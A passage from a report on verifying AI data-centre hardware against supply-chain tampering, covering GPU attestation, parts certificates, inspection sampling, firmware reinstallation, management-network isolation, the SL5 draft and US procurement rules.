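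Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good reply, alter the server and replay the recording. A nonce of 16 random bytes has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an old reply will practically never match a new request.

The device must also stop altered firmware from erasing its own measurement. Many servers keep measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that doesn't let software overwrite a stored value while the server is running. Software can only submit a new measurement *m*, which the TPM combines with the old value *R*:

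*R*(new) = hash(*R*(old) followed by *m*)

Once the TPM has recorded altered firmware, that firmware can add more measurements but has no practical way to produce the expected final value. This protection fails if the previous boot stage recorded a false measurement, so the root of trust, which makes the first measurement, must be correct.

A signature check at startup accepts any firmware version that the maker signed, and such checks have failed on several makers' BMCs. Attestation reports which version started, so that another computer can decide whether to accept it. Google's and Amazon's security chips support similar decisions inside the two companies' own clouds.

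### A server with eight accelerators

Suppose a lab receives a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and, separately, a list of the GPUs' identity numbers from the seller. An engineer starts the server from the lab's own operating-system image. A computer the lab already trusts then sends each GPU a different nonce, and a small processor inside each GPU returns the signed measurements.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the verifier can report for each GPU. The most useful ones might look like this, with a problem in GPU 5:

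| Check | The other seven GPUs | GPU 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonce matches | Yes | Yes |
| The certificate leads back to Nvidia and is still valid | Yes | Yes |
| The signature on the reply is valid | Yes | Yes |
| Debugging features are off | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia's signature on the reference values is valid | Yes | Yes |
| The measurements match | Yes | No |

The seven matching replies show that genuine Nvidia chips started firmware that Nvidia published. GPU 5 also has a genuine key, so it isn't a simple counterfeit, but at least one of its measurements differs from Nvidia's value.

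Altered firmware could cause the mismatch, but so could a fault or an unusual setting, because Nvidia also measures hardware settings and states that change while the GPU is running. If all eight GPUs had failed in the same way, the lab should first suspect its own setup or the wrong reference file. Since only one failed, it should keep model weights off the server, save the signed reply and ask Nvidia what the measurement covers. The oldest of Nvidia's three result formats can list each mismatched position with its expected and actual values.

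The seven GPUs that passed could still be running old firmware with known flaws, because the verifier fetches the reference values for whichever version each GPU reports. Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind a reference file or put it on hold, but the lab should still compare the version numbers with current security notices. It should also check that the eight replies contain the eight identities on the seller's list. Otherwise, altered software on the server could forward GPU 5's request to a good GPU elsewhere.

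Nvidia's software can run the whole check on the server itself, but an altered server could then display a false success message, so the lab in this example uses a separate computer. Someone must also act on the result. According to Nvidia, a GPU in confidential-computing mode, which protects data while the processors are using it, can't start work until an operator marks it ready. The same tool can check GPUs outside that mode, but the ready setting doesn't apply to them, so a failed check won't by itself keep them out of use.

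Nvidia's "driver" measurement has a misleading name. A developer asked about it on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* Nvidia's description refers to code that the driver loads onto the GPU. The measurement therefore doesn't seem to cover the much larger part of the driver that runs on the CPU, which the lab has to check another way.

### Checking the parts list

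GPU attestation doesn't show whether someone swapped the network card. A platform certificate helps detect such a swap. It is a parts list that the server maker signs at the factory and ties to a key in one machine, usually in its TPM.

Dell's version is Secured Component Verification (SCV). After assembly, a program lists the installed parts, and the server's iDRAC controller creates a secret key. Dell signs a certificate containing the list and the matching public key, and stores it in iDRAC. On delivery, the buyer runs Dell's tool, which checks the signature, makes iDRAC prove that it holds the secret key, and compares the list with the parts now in the server. The parts covered include processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards and plug-in cards.

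NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review of this system that Dell commissioned, focused on interdiction and left out attacks inside the factory. If a worker fitted a bad card before Dell made the list, the certificate would record that card as correct. Most parts also can't prove their identity. At the time of the review, only iDRAC and the TPM could answer a cryptographic challenge, while the others just reported details that a good counterfeit could copy.

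A parts list doesn't show what firmware a genuine part contains. Dell relied on separate startup checks to verify firmware, and NCC Group found that they covered iDRAC's entire operating system, even if someone had rewritten its flash chip. NCC Group still advised buyers to reset iDRAC and wipe the boot drive before using a new server, because an attacker could have changed iDRAC's settings or the operating system on the drive. The startup check on Supermicro's X13SEM-F covered much less than Dell's.

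### NIST's tested arrangement

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown et al., 2022) describes how NIST and several manufacturers combined such tools in a laboratory. They tested laptops and three servers: a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine with an Intel server board. These are general-purpose servers, so the project is a better guide to checking the host than the accelerators.

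The engineers started the Dell and HPE servers over the network from clean operating systems, so that the checking tools didn't depend on whatever was on the disks. Dell's and HPE's tools then compared each machine with its factory certificate. For the Intel server, the administrator could download the certificate from an Intel website by entering the serial number. A program from Eclypsium looked for unexpected or outdated firmware. A machine that passed went into the asset register, where the team could keep monitoring it.

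Boyens and colleagues recommend doing this on a quarantine network. That would also protect an unpatched server from attackers elsewhere in the building who might exploit the 2026 flaw in network startup.

The project's most complete checks were on three Seagate hard drives in an enclosure attached to the Intel server. Each drive first signed a timestamp to prove that it was a genuine Seagate product. It then signed a 16-byte nonce along with hashes of its firmware, and the tool compared the hashes with the correct values. Seagate had given those values directly to the project team. An ordinary buyer can't use the signed hashes to check the firmware unless the manufacturer publishes the correct values.

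Repairs caused another difficulty, because a replacement part doesn't match the factory's list. On some of the laptops, the team handled this with "delta" certificates, which the owner signs to record each change. An AI data centre where hardware fails every day would need many of these, and anyone authorised to sign them could make a bad part look legitimate.

NIST calls the arrangement a prototype. The engineers didn't hire attackers to test it, so the prototype shows that the tools can work together but not how well they would withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

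### Components that check one another

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, is meant to let a BMC verify which component is replying. It gives components a common way to request certificates, send challenges and exchange measurements. A BMC could use it to check a replacement network card before trusting the card's reports.

Both components must support SPDM, and something has to enforce the result. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 network processor and the NVLink 6 switch chip. Nvidia also publishes the reference values. The IETF, which develops internet standards, shows entries for GPU, network-card and switch firmware in Nvidia's public service.

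Supermicro lists remote attestation among the features of its X12 to X14 and H12 to H14 server families, and describes it as a way to detect changes in hardware and firmware. The list also includes SPDM management, which Supermicro planned for the end of 2024. A buyer should get confirmation that the exact model supports these features, and ask which component collects the measurements. If the BMC's ordinary software collects them, an attacker who has altered that software could supply false measurements.

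| Tool | What it can confirm | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Dell's SCV | The parts match Dell's factory record | PowerEdge servers, including the 16th generation |
| HPE's certificate tool | The parts match HPE's factory record | Selected ProLiant servers, with a DL360 Gen10 in NIST's test |
| SPDM | A component's identity and firmware | Nvidia's ConnectX-7 to ConnectX-9, BlueField-3 and NVLink 6 switch, among others |
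| Nvidia's GPU attestation | A GPU's identity, firmware and some settings | Hopper (such as the H100), Blackwell and Rubin GPUs |
| Supermicro's remote attestation | Changes to hardware and firmware | Products in the X12–X14 and H12–H14 families, subject to model |

Dell added support for its 16th-generation servers in version 1.7 of SCV. The buyer should check that its order includes SCV, because nobody can recreate the factory record after delivery. For single GPUs, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process as for the older Hopper chips, so a lab with both can use one procedure.

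In a conference talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) called the existing technologies a patchwork and said that much of what a verifiable data centre needs hasn't been standardised. A lab buying from Dell, Supermicro and Nvidia may therefore have to run several tools and work out for itself which components none of them covers.

### What a correct reply can't show

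A part with no firmware or identity doesn't appear in any reply. An implant that only listens to a wire wouldn't change any measurement. As with verified boot, an implant that alters firmware on its way to a processor can go undetected if the altered portion isn't checked. An implant on a console port doesn't need to alter firmware.

Measurements usually describe the firmware at startup, so they can miss an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running code and takes control without changing the stored version. Flawed firmware from the maker also matches its reference values, but attestation at least gives the buyer a trustworthy version number to check for known flaws.

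This method depends on trusting the manufacturer. Someone who stole its certificate-signing key could make a counterfeit look genuine. Nvidia creates a GPU's reference values when it builds the firmware and driver, so malicious code that an insider added before the build would match them. Using a second verifier doesn't necessarily remove this dependence. Intel offers a service that checks its processors and Nvidia's GPUs together, but Nvidia's own service still checks the GPU against Nvidia's reference values.

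A chip that has been altered internally can also still give the correct reply. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip against its design is an unsolved research problem.

Using NVIDIA's attestation service also slightly reduces a customer's privacy, because NVIDIA collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A lab that checks every GPU this way would tell its supplier roughly which GPUs are in use and where.

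### Attacks with physical access

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protections that confidential computing relies on in Intel and AMD processors. The most recent of these attacks, TEE.fail, uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot, with parts that cost under $1,000 according to SecurityWeek. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, but TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms the work covered.

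Besides reading protected data, the researchers sometimes recovered the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that a verifier will accept. The researchers also used stolen CPU keys to get around the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, though the reports don't describe them extracting a GPU's own key. The GPU's fast memory is in the same package as its processor, where a device made for a memory slot wouldn't fit.

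*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker must also have compromised the core of the operating system. That would be difficult in a guarded data centre, but not for someone who is alone with the server in a warehouse and can start it with any software. In principle, that person could extract the key, repack the server and later use the key to impersonate it.

Chipmakers generally exclude such attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist. When researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham reported one against AMD's protected virtual machines, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announced no fix because the attack fell outside the company's threat model. This exclusion makes sense for a cloud company with guarded buildings, but it is a problem for a direct buyer, whose servers spend weeks in other people's custody.

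An AMD bulletin of 11 August 2026 concerns the security processor inside AMD's server chips, which produces the attestation reports. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) explains that returning the processor to firmware from before a 2024 patch could expose an old flaw again and let an attacker run their own code on it. Such an attacker could presumably falsify the reports.

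AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* again places the attack outside the threat model because it requires physical access, but AMD still released fixes, some of them in December 2025, eight months before the bulletin. Supermicro lists new startup firmware for about 40 boards, including the H13DSG-OM for AMD's accelerators. A buyer with these boards should install the new firmware and make sure the verifier rejects older versions.

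Some attacks on attestation don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud operator could read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to cover the same flaw. Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights, and AMD has released or planned fixes for the affected chips.

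All this research concerns the CPU's protected modes. It weakens the plan to release model weights only to servers whose attestation is correct, but it does less to undermine checking a GPU's firmware on delivery.

### Blackwell and the chips after it

These attacks strengthen the draft SL5 standard's two criticisms of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, that they depend on the CPU's protected mode and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. In one mode that Nvidia describes for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, each GPU is assigned to a virtual machine that an Intel or AMD CPU protects. If an attacker defeats the CPU's protection, a genuine GPU can end up running work for the wrong software.

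Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that control access to their own memory regardless of what the CPU does, encrypt their links to one another, and resist physical tampering. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system, so the idea is at least plausible.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack meets some of the items on this list. StorageReview reports that the rack extends confidential computing across its CPUs, GPUs and the links between GPUs, and encrypts data on every connection. That should make it much harder to steal weights by tapping a link. Nvidia doesn't appear to have said whether a Rubin GPU can isolate its memory without relying on the CPU, or whether its threat model now includes physical attacks.

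Checking a whole rack is also harder than checking one chip. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, gave a talk in June about attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. The open problems they listed included inconsistent implementations and the difficulty of linking separate components together. Without that link, an attacker can relay a request to a genuine component elsewhere or substitute one component for another, even though every signature is valid.

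## What can a smaller buyer check, and what will the checks miss?

A smaller buyer, such as an inference start-up with a few hundred servers and no hardware laboratory, can electronically check every machine's firmware, parts and identity, and can open a few machines for inspection. These checks should catch most counterfeits, swapped parts and rewritten flash chips. They will probably miss a well-made implant in a single server, and almost certainly miss a change inside a chip or malicious code that the maker has signed.

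A sensible programme of checks starts before the buyer signs the order, when it has the most bargaining power. The buyer has the best chance of catching tampering before a server joins its network.

| Step | What it guards against | What the buyer needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | Counterfeits and relabelled used parts | Time for research | An insider at a reputable maker |
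| Contract terms | Unannounced changes and confusion over who inspects | A lawyer and some bargaining power | Anything the supplier hides or doesn't know |
| Sealed delivery | Interdiction | Photographs, and seal numbers sent separately | Tampering before sealing, or a skilled opening of the seal |
| Acceptance checks | Altered firmware, swapped parts and faulty chips | A separate test network and an engineer who knows firmware | Implants that change nothing the checks measure |
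| Reinstalling firmware | Altered or outdated code | The maker's files and hashes | Added hardware, and malicious code with a valid signature |
| Isolating the management network | Remote attacks on BMCs | A network engineer | Attacks from the host or from a component |
| Watching for change | Later tampering and bad replacement parts | Staff who follow up alerts | Tampering that was there from the start |

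### Choosing suppliers

NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161, 2022) says that buying from the manufacturer or its authorised distributors and resellers reduces risk. This costs the buyer little beyond any discount a broker might have offered, and it would have kept out Onur Aksoy's relabelled Cisco equipment. It protects much less against insiders, since staff of both Nvidia and Supermicro allegedly took part in the Taiwanese smuggling case.

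For off-the-shelf products, the guide suggests finding out whether the maker has already tested for counterfeits and verified where its components came from, or asking for proof. A small buyer can do this by email, and should also ask about the startup check, old firmware versions and signing keys, because it can't add those protections after delivery.

NIST also recommends using several suppliers to avoid depending on one. This helps keep a lab running if one supplier fails, but it can make the model easier to steal, because a thief may need only one compromised server that holds it. If two server makers each have an independent 2% chance of being compromised, buying from both instead of one raises the chance that at least one of the lab's suppliers is compromised from 2% to almost 4%.

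Using two suppliers does reduce the risk of theft if an attacker has to defeat both suppliers' equipment, which isn't the case for servers standing side by side. For links between data centres, the draft SL5 standard requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. With the same 2% figures, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%.

### Contract terms

The contract should specify which checks the buyer will make and what happens if a server fails them. NIST's guide recommends written acceptance criteria, but it also allows an organisation to accept off-the-shelf products without verification if it has authorised this. A supplier or data-centre operator could therefore follow the guide without anyone opening a server.

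A useful parts list gives the maker and model number of each component, with clear photographs of both sides of a clean board, so that an inspector can look up an odd component. The firmware inventory should give the version, hash and signer of the code on each component. NIST wants similar software lists to be digitally signed, and warns that organisations that can't analyse the data are unlikely to become safer by collecting it. A start-up with one suitable engineer might sensibly ask first about the BMC, the CPU startup code, the network cards and the accelerators.

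Manufacturers often substitute small parts when supplies run short, so the contract should require the supplier to announce each substitution before shipping. Otherwise, innocent changes will set off false alarms, and inspectors will get used to ignoring alarms. NIST's advice on notification agreements is general and doesn't mention substitutions, so the buyer needs to write this term itself.

The supplier should also require its subcontractors to take on the same duties, including screening staff who can change the design or firmware. NIST recommends this, and also recommends researching the suppliers' own suppliers, as far as the fourth and fifth companies in the chain. A start-up probably can't audit a factory that far down the chain, but it can ask the OEM to name the contract manufacturer and rack integrator, and to confirm in writing that both have accepted the terms.

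The purchase contract needs a separate clause on spare parts. NIST gives the example of an invented company that uses more than 1,000 telecoms parts, costing $200 each, which the maker no longer sells. The company replaces about 10% of them a year, so new ones would cost roughly $20,000 a year, while changing the system to accept a newer model would cost about $1 million. That gives the company a reason to buy second-hand, but in the example the counterfeits on that market look identical to the real parts. A lab can reduce this risk by ordering spares with the original servers and stating in the contract when, if ever, a repairer may use second-hand parts.

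The right to reject a server is of little use if the lab can't wait for another one. The contract could set a deadline for replacements and require the supplier to keep a few tested machines in reserve. A lease should also specify whether the lab, the owner or the operator can refuse a delivery. NIST advises a clear division of responsibilities when several providers are involved, as they are at Anthropic's TPU sites.

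None of this has a published price. Large suppliers may offer a small customer only their standard terms, or charge extra for changes. If the buyer can get only a few concessions, the most useful are probably photographs of a clean board, firmware hashes and notice of substitutions, because the later checks depend on them. Similarly, IAPS says that including security in a whole data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

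### Delivery and acceptance

The shipper should seal each crate, photograph the seals and send their numbers to the buyer separately. The receiving staff should compare the numbers before cutting any seals, and record who held the crate at each stage. This takes minutes, needs no technical skill and catches careless interference, but servers still need the other checks even if the seals are intact.

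Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a NIST list of reasons to inspect equipment more closely, including changes in the packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. If one shipment out of ten came from a different warehouse, for example, it would make sense for a buyer to open more of the servers in that shipment.

The lab should run the electronic checks next, on a quarantine network with no route to its other machines. An engineer compares each server's parts with the factory list and requests attestation from every component that supports it. Once someone has written the scripts, checking 500 servers takes little more work than checking 50, so the lab should check every server rather than a sample.

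On the BMC, the engineer should also look for unexpected user accounts, reset the settings and, on some machines, read the flash chip with external equipment. If that took half an hour per server, one person would need almost four working weeks to check 300 servers. A start-up might read the chips on a few dozen machines and rely on attestation for the rest.

Acceptance testing should also check whether the accelerators calculate correctly. The engineer can run the same repeatable calculation on every GPU under full load for several days and compare the answers. A GPU whose answers differ from the others' is probably faulty. This test wouldn't find dormant sabotage, but faulty chips are much more common than sabotaged ones, and the lab needs to find them.

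NIST says that organisations should inspect critical equipment for signs of tampering before they use it and periodically afterwards. It acknowledges that tests for counterfeits and origin can take significant resources, and recommends prioritising the most critical components and the most effective tests. For a lab, the critical components are those that can access the model or the network, so a network card matters more than a fan.

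### How many servers to open

Opening a server and comparing its boards with photographs takes too long to do for a large delivery, so the buyer has to choose a sample. Suppose that someone has altered a share *f* of the servers and that an inspection always detects the alteration. The chance that one randomly chosen server is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore:

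1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the servers are altered, 299 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This number hardly depends on the size of the delivery when the delivery is large, but it falls somewhat for a small one. In a delivery of 1,000 servers with ten altered, 258 inspections are enough.

If only one of 10,000 servers is altered, inspecting 300 gives the buyer a 3% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to inspect 9,500.

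Real inspections miss things. If an inspection detects an altered server with probability *d*, then *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *d*:

| Chance of detecting an altered server when inspecting it | 1% altered: chance that 299 inspections find one | 1% altered: inspections needed for 95% | One altered in 10,000: chance that 300 inspections find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | 3% |
| 50% | 78% | 598 | 1.5% |
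| 10% | 26% | 2,995 | 0.3% |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that each miss is bad luck, such as a tired inspector overlooking a part. Some methods can't detect certain kinds of implant at all. If an X-ray from above doesn't show an extra layer of silicon inside a package, X-raying twice as many boards the same way won't help. The buyer would do better to use a second method on fewer boards.

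Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If one clean board in 100 looks suspicious, 299 inspections will produce about three false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. The most thorough methods quickly become impractical. D'Antoine's team took roughly 950 X-ray images per board, so inspecting 299 boards the same way would require about 284,000 images.

The buyer has to choose which servers to check, using random numbers, after they arrive. A supplier who chooses them can pick clean ones, much as the smugglers allegedly picked a friendly auditor. Checking some servers from every shipment and factory also helps, because tampering at one warehouse would affect only the machines that passed through it.

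Sampling works well against mass tampering. If an attacker altered 1% of a 5,000-server order, the buyer would receive 50 altered servers, and finding one would probably lead the buyer to search the rest. Sampling is much less likely to catch an attacker who alters a single machine, chosen because the lab will use it for something valuable.

The lab can make it harder for a thief to choose which server to alter. Suppose it buys 10,000 servers but will keep its most valuable model on only 100 of them. If it picks the 100 at random after delivery, a single altered server has a 1% chance of being among them, and the lab can inspect all 100 closely before loading the model. This is a much better use of 100 inspections than spreading them across the whole fleet. It doesn't work for a company that runs the same model on every server, because a thief could then steal the model from any altered server.

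### Reinstalling the firmware

A buyer should reinstall the firmware on every server before using it, even if the version is already current. This removes most code that someone added in transit and fixes known flaws in machines that have spent months in a warehouse. NIST says updates should come directly from the OEM unless the buyer distributes them through its own system.

An engineer can download the firmware files once, check their hashes through a separate channel, perhaps by phoning the supplier's account manager, and put the approved files on an internal server. Every machine then gets its firmware from that server.

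Restarting the servers and dealing with failed updates may take days. The buyer should install the firmware before the final attestation so it can compare the result with the version it meant to install.

Altered BMC firmware can survive an ordinary update, as *iLOBleed* did, so a technician should rewrite the flash chip directly on any server that looks suspicious or will hold the most valuable model. This takes more skill than running an update because a mistake can leave the server unable to start.

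### Isolating the management network

Isolation protects BMCs whose flaws the maker hasn't fixed yet, and it is probably the most valuable step for its price. It needs an ordinary network engineer, some switches and a few days of configuration. Many racks already have a separate management switch.

The BMCs should use their own network ports, with the option to share the server's ordinary port turned off. Their network should have no route to the internet, and staff should reach it only through a gateway that requires a strong login and records what they do. The engineer should turn off IPMI and the link from the host to the BMC where the lab doesn't need them, and give every BMC a new random password.

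Many isolated networks still let every BMC connect to every other one, so an attacker who takes over one can reach the rest. Most business-grade switches can prevent this by letting each BMC communicate only with the gateway. The engineer should test the result by plugging a laptop into a switch port meant for a BMC and trying to reach a neighbouring BMC and an outside address.

The gateway is also a good place to watch for implants. A BMC rarely has a legitimate reason to start a connection, and the lab can provide the services it usually needs, such as the correct time, from its own servers. Any attempt to connect elsewhere deserves investigation. Monitoring these attempts would catch a crude implant that tried to contact its owner, but not one that waited for a command or sent its data through the host.

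Thiergart and colleagues go much further. They would disconnect the whole network where a lab develops its most sensitive models from the outside world, and physically limit how fast data can leave the part that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte would take about three months to leave. Their draft doesn't set a specific limit, because that depends on the model's size and how much useful output the lab has to let through.

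An inference company can't disconnect its servers from its customers, but it could limit their outgoing traffic. Text answers are tiny compared with model weights, so the limit might barely affect normal service. It would still work if every inspection had missed an implant, so it complements the hardware checks well. The limit has to be enforced by separate equipment that the servers can't reconfigure. It doesn't protect against sabotage, and a thief with enough time could still take a small model.

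### Watching for change

The acceptance checks give the lab a baseline for each machine. The lab should repeat the electronic checks whenever a server restarts and after every repair, and investigate any difference that no work order explains. Replacement parts should go through the quarantine network like new servers, even when downtime is costing money. If a server was already altered when the lab recorded its baseline, later comparisons will not reveal the alteration.

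Commercial tools can do much of this work. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document for the Pentagon, claims that the company's platform compares firmware with a database of over 15 million known-good images, finds hidden back doors, and inventories the components of AI servers without disrupting training. Such a database could save a small buyer a lot of time, because many makers don't publish convenient lists of hashes. But the document gives no figures for how much tampering the platform misses or how often it raises false alarms.

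Before paying for a tool that is supposed to detect tampering, a buyer can test it. The buyer could make a harmless change to one server's firmware, as Eclypsium did with a server it rented from IBM, and see whether the tool detects it. The buyer should also change a BMC setting and swap a network card, because a tool that detects altered firmware may miss both. It should also ask whether the tool reads the firmware directly or relies on what the BMC reports.

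A monitoring tool with access to every server would be useful to an attacker, so the lab should give it read-only access to firmware if the product allows this.

### How the SL5 draft compares

The March 2026 SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the strictest published security benchmark for an AI lab. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the think tank RAND. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

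The draft calls for labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them but doesn't set a sample size. To confirm that the security features work, the testers check that the host can't read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

A small buyer can find some flaws in a feature's design by testing one or two units, because every unit of the same model and firmware version has the same design flaws. For example, the buyer could change one byte in a firmware update, try to install the altered update on a spare accelerator, and check that the accelerator rejects it. Testing one or two units would tell the buyer almost nothing about whether someone had tampered with the others.

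To detect tampering, the draft calls for physically inspecting critical hardware before use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. It attributes this guidance to NIST, but the inspection passage in SP 800-161 doesn't name any techniques. NIST's broader catalogue of security controls, which the draft also quotes, does list X-rays as a possible assessment. A start-up could hire an outside laboratory to X-ray a few boards, but it is unlikely to do so repeatedly for a whole fleet.

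Other demands, such as influencing a chip's security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, are realistic only for a very large buyer. Another demand in the draft is that the chipmaker guard against tampering during design and manufacture. A company ordering a few hundred GPUs can only choose among existing chips.

A start-up also has little power to create a second source of accelerators or make a distant subcontractor accept an audit. Where the market doesn't offer several suppliers, the draft recommends other protections. Even a very large lab can't buy everything on the list. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which approves chip factories for sensitive work, is open to private companies only when they are working on a government contract.

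A small buyer can still copy the cheaper, mostly clerical parts, such as keeping an inventory of suppliers that records how critical each one is, or a list of approved manufacturers. If a supplier announced a problem, the lab could use these records to quickly identify which machines to check.

### Sharing the work

Very large buyers have long commissioned security reviews of the components they use, but Microsoft says the results usually reached only the data-centre company involved. OCP SAFE, the review scheme of the Open Compute Project, is meant to let many customers rely on the same review. According to the project's *OCP Security Appraisal Framework & Enablement*, short reports on the reviews are available alongside approved devices on its online marketplace.

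Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process. The maker gives an approved review company its internal documents, schematics and board layout, and lets it question the engineers. The reviewers first work out who might attack the device and how. They then look for flaws at one of three levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

1. Flaws that could compromise a single component, which the reviewers may look for in its source code.
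2. Weaknesses in how components interact, such as one trusting another without good reason.
3. Resistance to physical attack, which may involve disturbing the chip's power supply to make it skip a check.

The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewers test again. A small buyer benefits from the reviewers' access, which it could never negotiate for itself. In one recent review at the third level, the reviewers showed within a short time that bypassing the startup check on a device's main chip was plausible.

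The scheme has no pass or fail, so a published report doesn't certify that a device is safe. The maker decides whether to publish, so a device without a report may never have been reviewed, or the maker may have kept a bad result private. Kondziela and colleagues recommend publishing a report even if it lists open problems, but a maker could prefer not to. They work for NCC Group, which sells these reviews and helped create the scheme, so they have an interest in promoting it.

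Each endorsement covers one firmware version of one product, so a new version needs another review. A buyer should compare the version in the report with the one on its servers, find out which level the reviewers reached, and ask the maker for the full report under a confidentiality agreement. Reviewers look for flaws in the maker's design and code, but their review doesn't show whether someone altered the buyer's own copy.

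Two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra, followed by a retest (NCC Group, 2023). At an assumed rate of $2,000 a day, the main review would have cost $60,000. That is a lot for one start-up, but a group of 20 could split it for $3,000 each. A complete BMC has far more code than Caliptra, so reviewing it would probably take longer.

Buyers could share physical inspection in the same way. Suppose ten companies buy the same server model and each opens 30 machines. If 1% of the production run is altered and inspections are perfect, each company has a 26% chance of finding an altered server, and the chance that at least one of the ten finds one is 95%. A shared laboratory could also collect photographs and X-rays of normal boards, which would reduce false alarms for every buyer.

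This only helps if the companies share results quickly and the tampering affects all their orders. An attacker who altered only one company's delivery would leave the other nine with clean machines. Makers might also refuse to give a shared laboratory their design files, although SAFE suggests some will share them with an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. A server that leaves the building for inspection has to pass the acceptance checks again when it returns, because more people have handled it.

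### What US rules require

No US rule covered here requires a private lab to inspect the servers it buys for its own use. SP 800-161 is written mainly for federal agencies, though other organisations can follow it voluntarily. Its recommendations become binding on a supplier when a customer writes them into a contract.

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act covers certain Chinese telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. The US Department of Defense's *Information Security and Supply Chain Security*, which contains the department's own version of the rule, names equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Part A stops federal agencies from buying such equipment, and Part B stops them from contracting with companies that use it, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A lab that sells AI services to the government therefore has to know whether its own network contains any.

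*FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes proposed changes to how the government applies this law. By submitting an offer, a company would declare that it complies, based on a "reasonable inquiry" into information it already has. This inquiry explicitly doesn't include an audit. The company would have 72 hours to disclose a problem. The ban on supplying the equipment would also apply to subcontractors, but the ban on using it would not.

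Section 889 covers particular manufacturers, and a company can comply without opening a server. A machine with no Huawei or ZTE parts could still contain firmware that someone has altered.

Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act became law in December 2025. The text, in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and draw on NIST's guides where feasible. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors follow it.

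The section's duties will apply only to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. The strictest requirements are supposed to give protection similar to that of national security systems, but the secretary also has to weigh the downside of slowing AI development. The section required a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for finishing the framework.

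Section 1513 defines the technology it covers as an AI system and "all associated components", with examples such as source code, model weights, data and testing software. It doesn't list servers or accelerators, although its reference to counterfeit parts suggests that Congress had some hardware in mind. Eclypsium tells potential customers that the section targets the underlying hardware and firmware, which is a possible reading but a stronger one than the text supports. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* notes that Section 1512 separately requires a policy for the Defense Department's own AI systems, and that this policy must also address counterfeit parts.

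Another rule could make parts lists easier to get. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a planned ban on federal purchases of electronics containing chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban would take effect on 23 December 2027, with limited exceptions. Server makers that sell to the government would have to find out which of their products contain these chips, including the cheap ones on power supplies and network cards. A private buyer could ask for the same information, and the maker would find it harder to claim not to have it.
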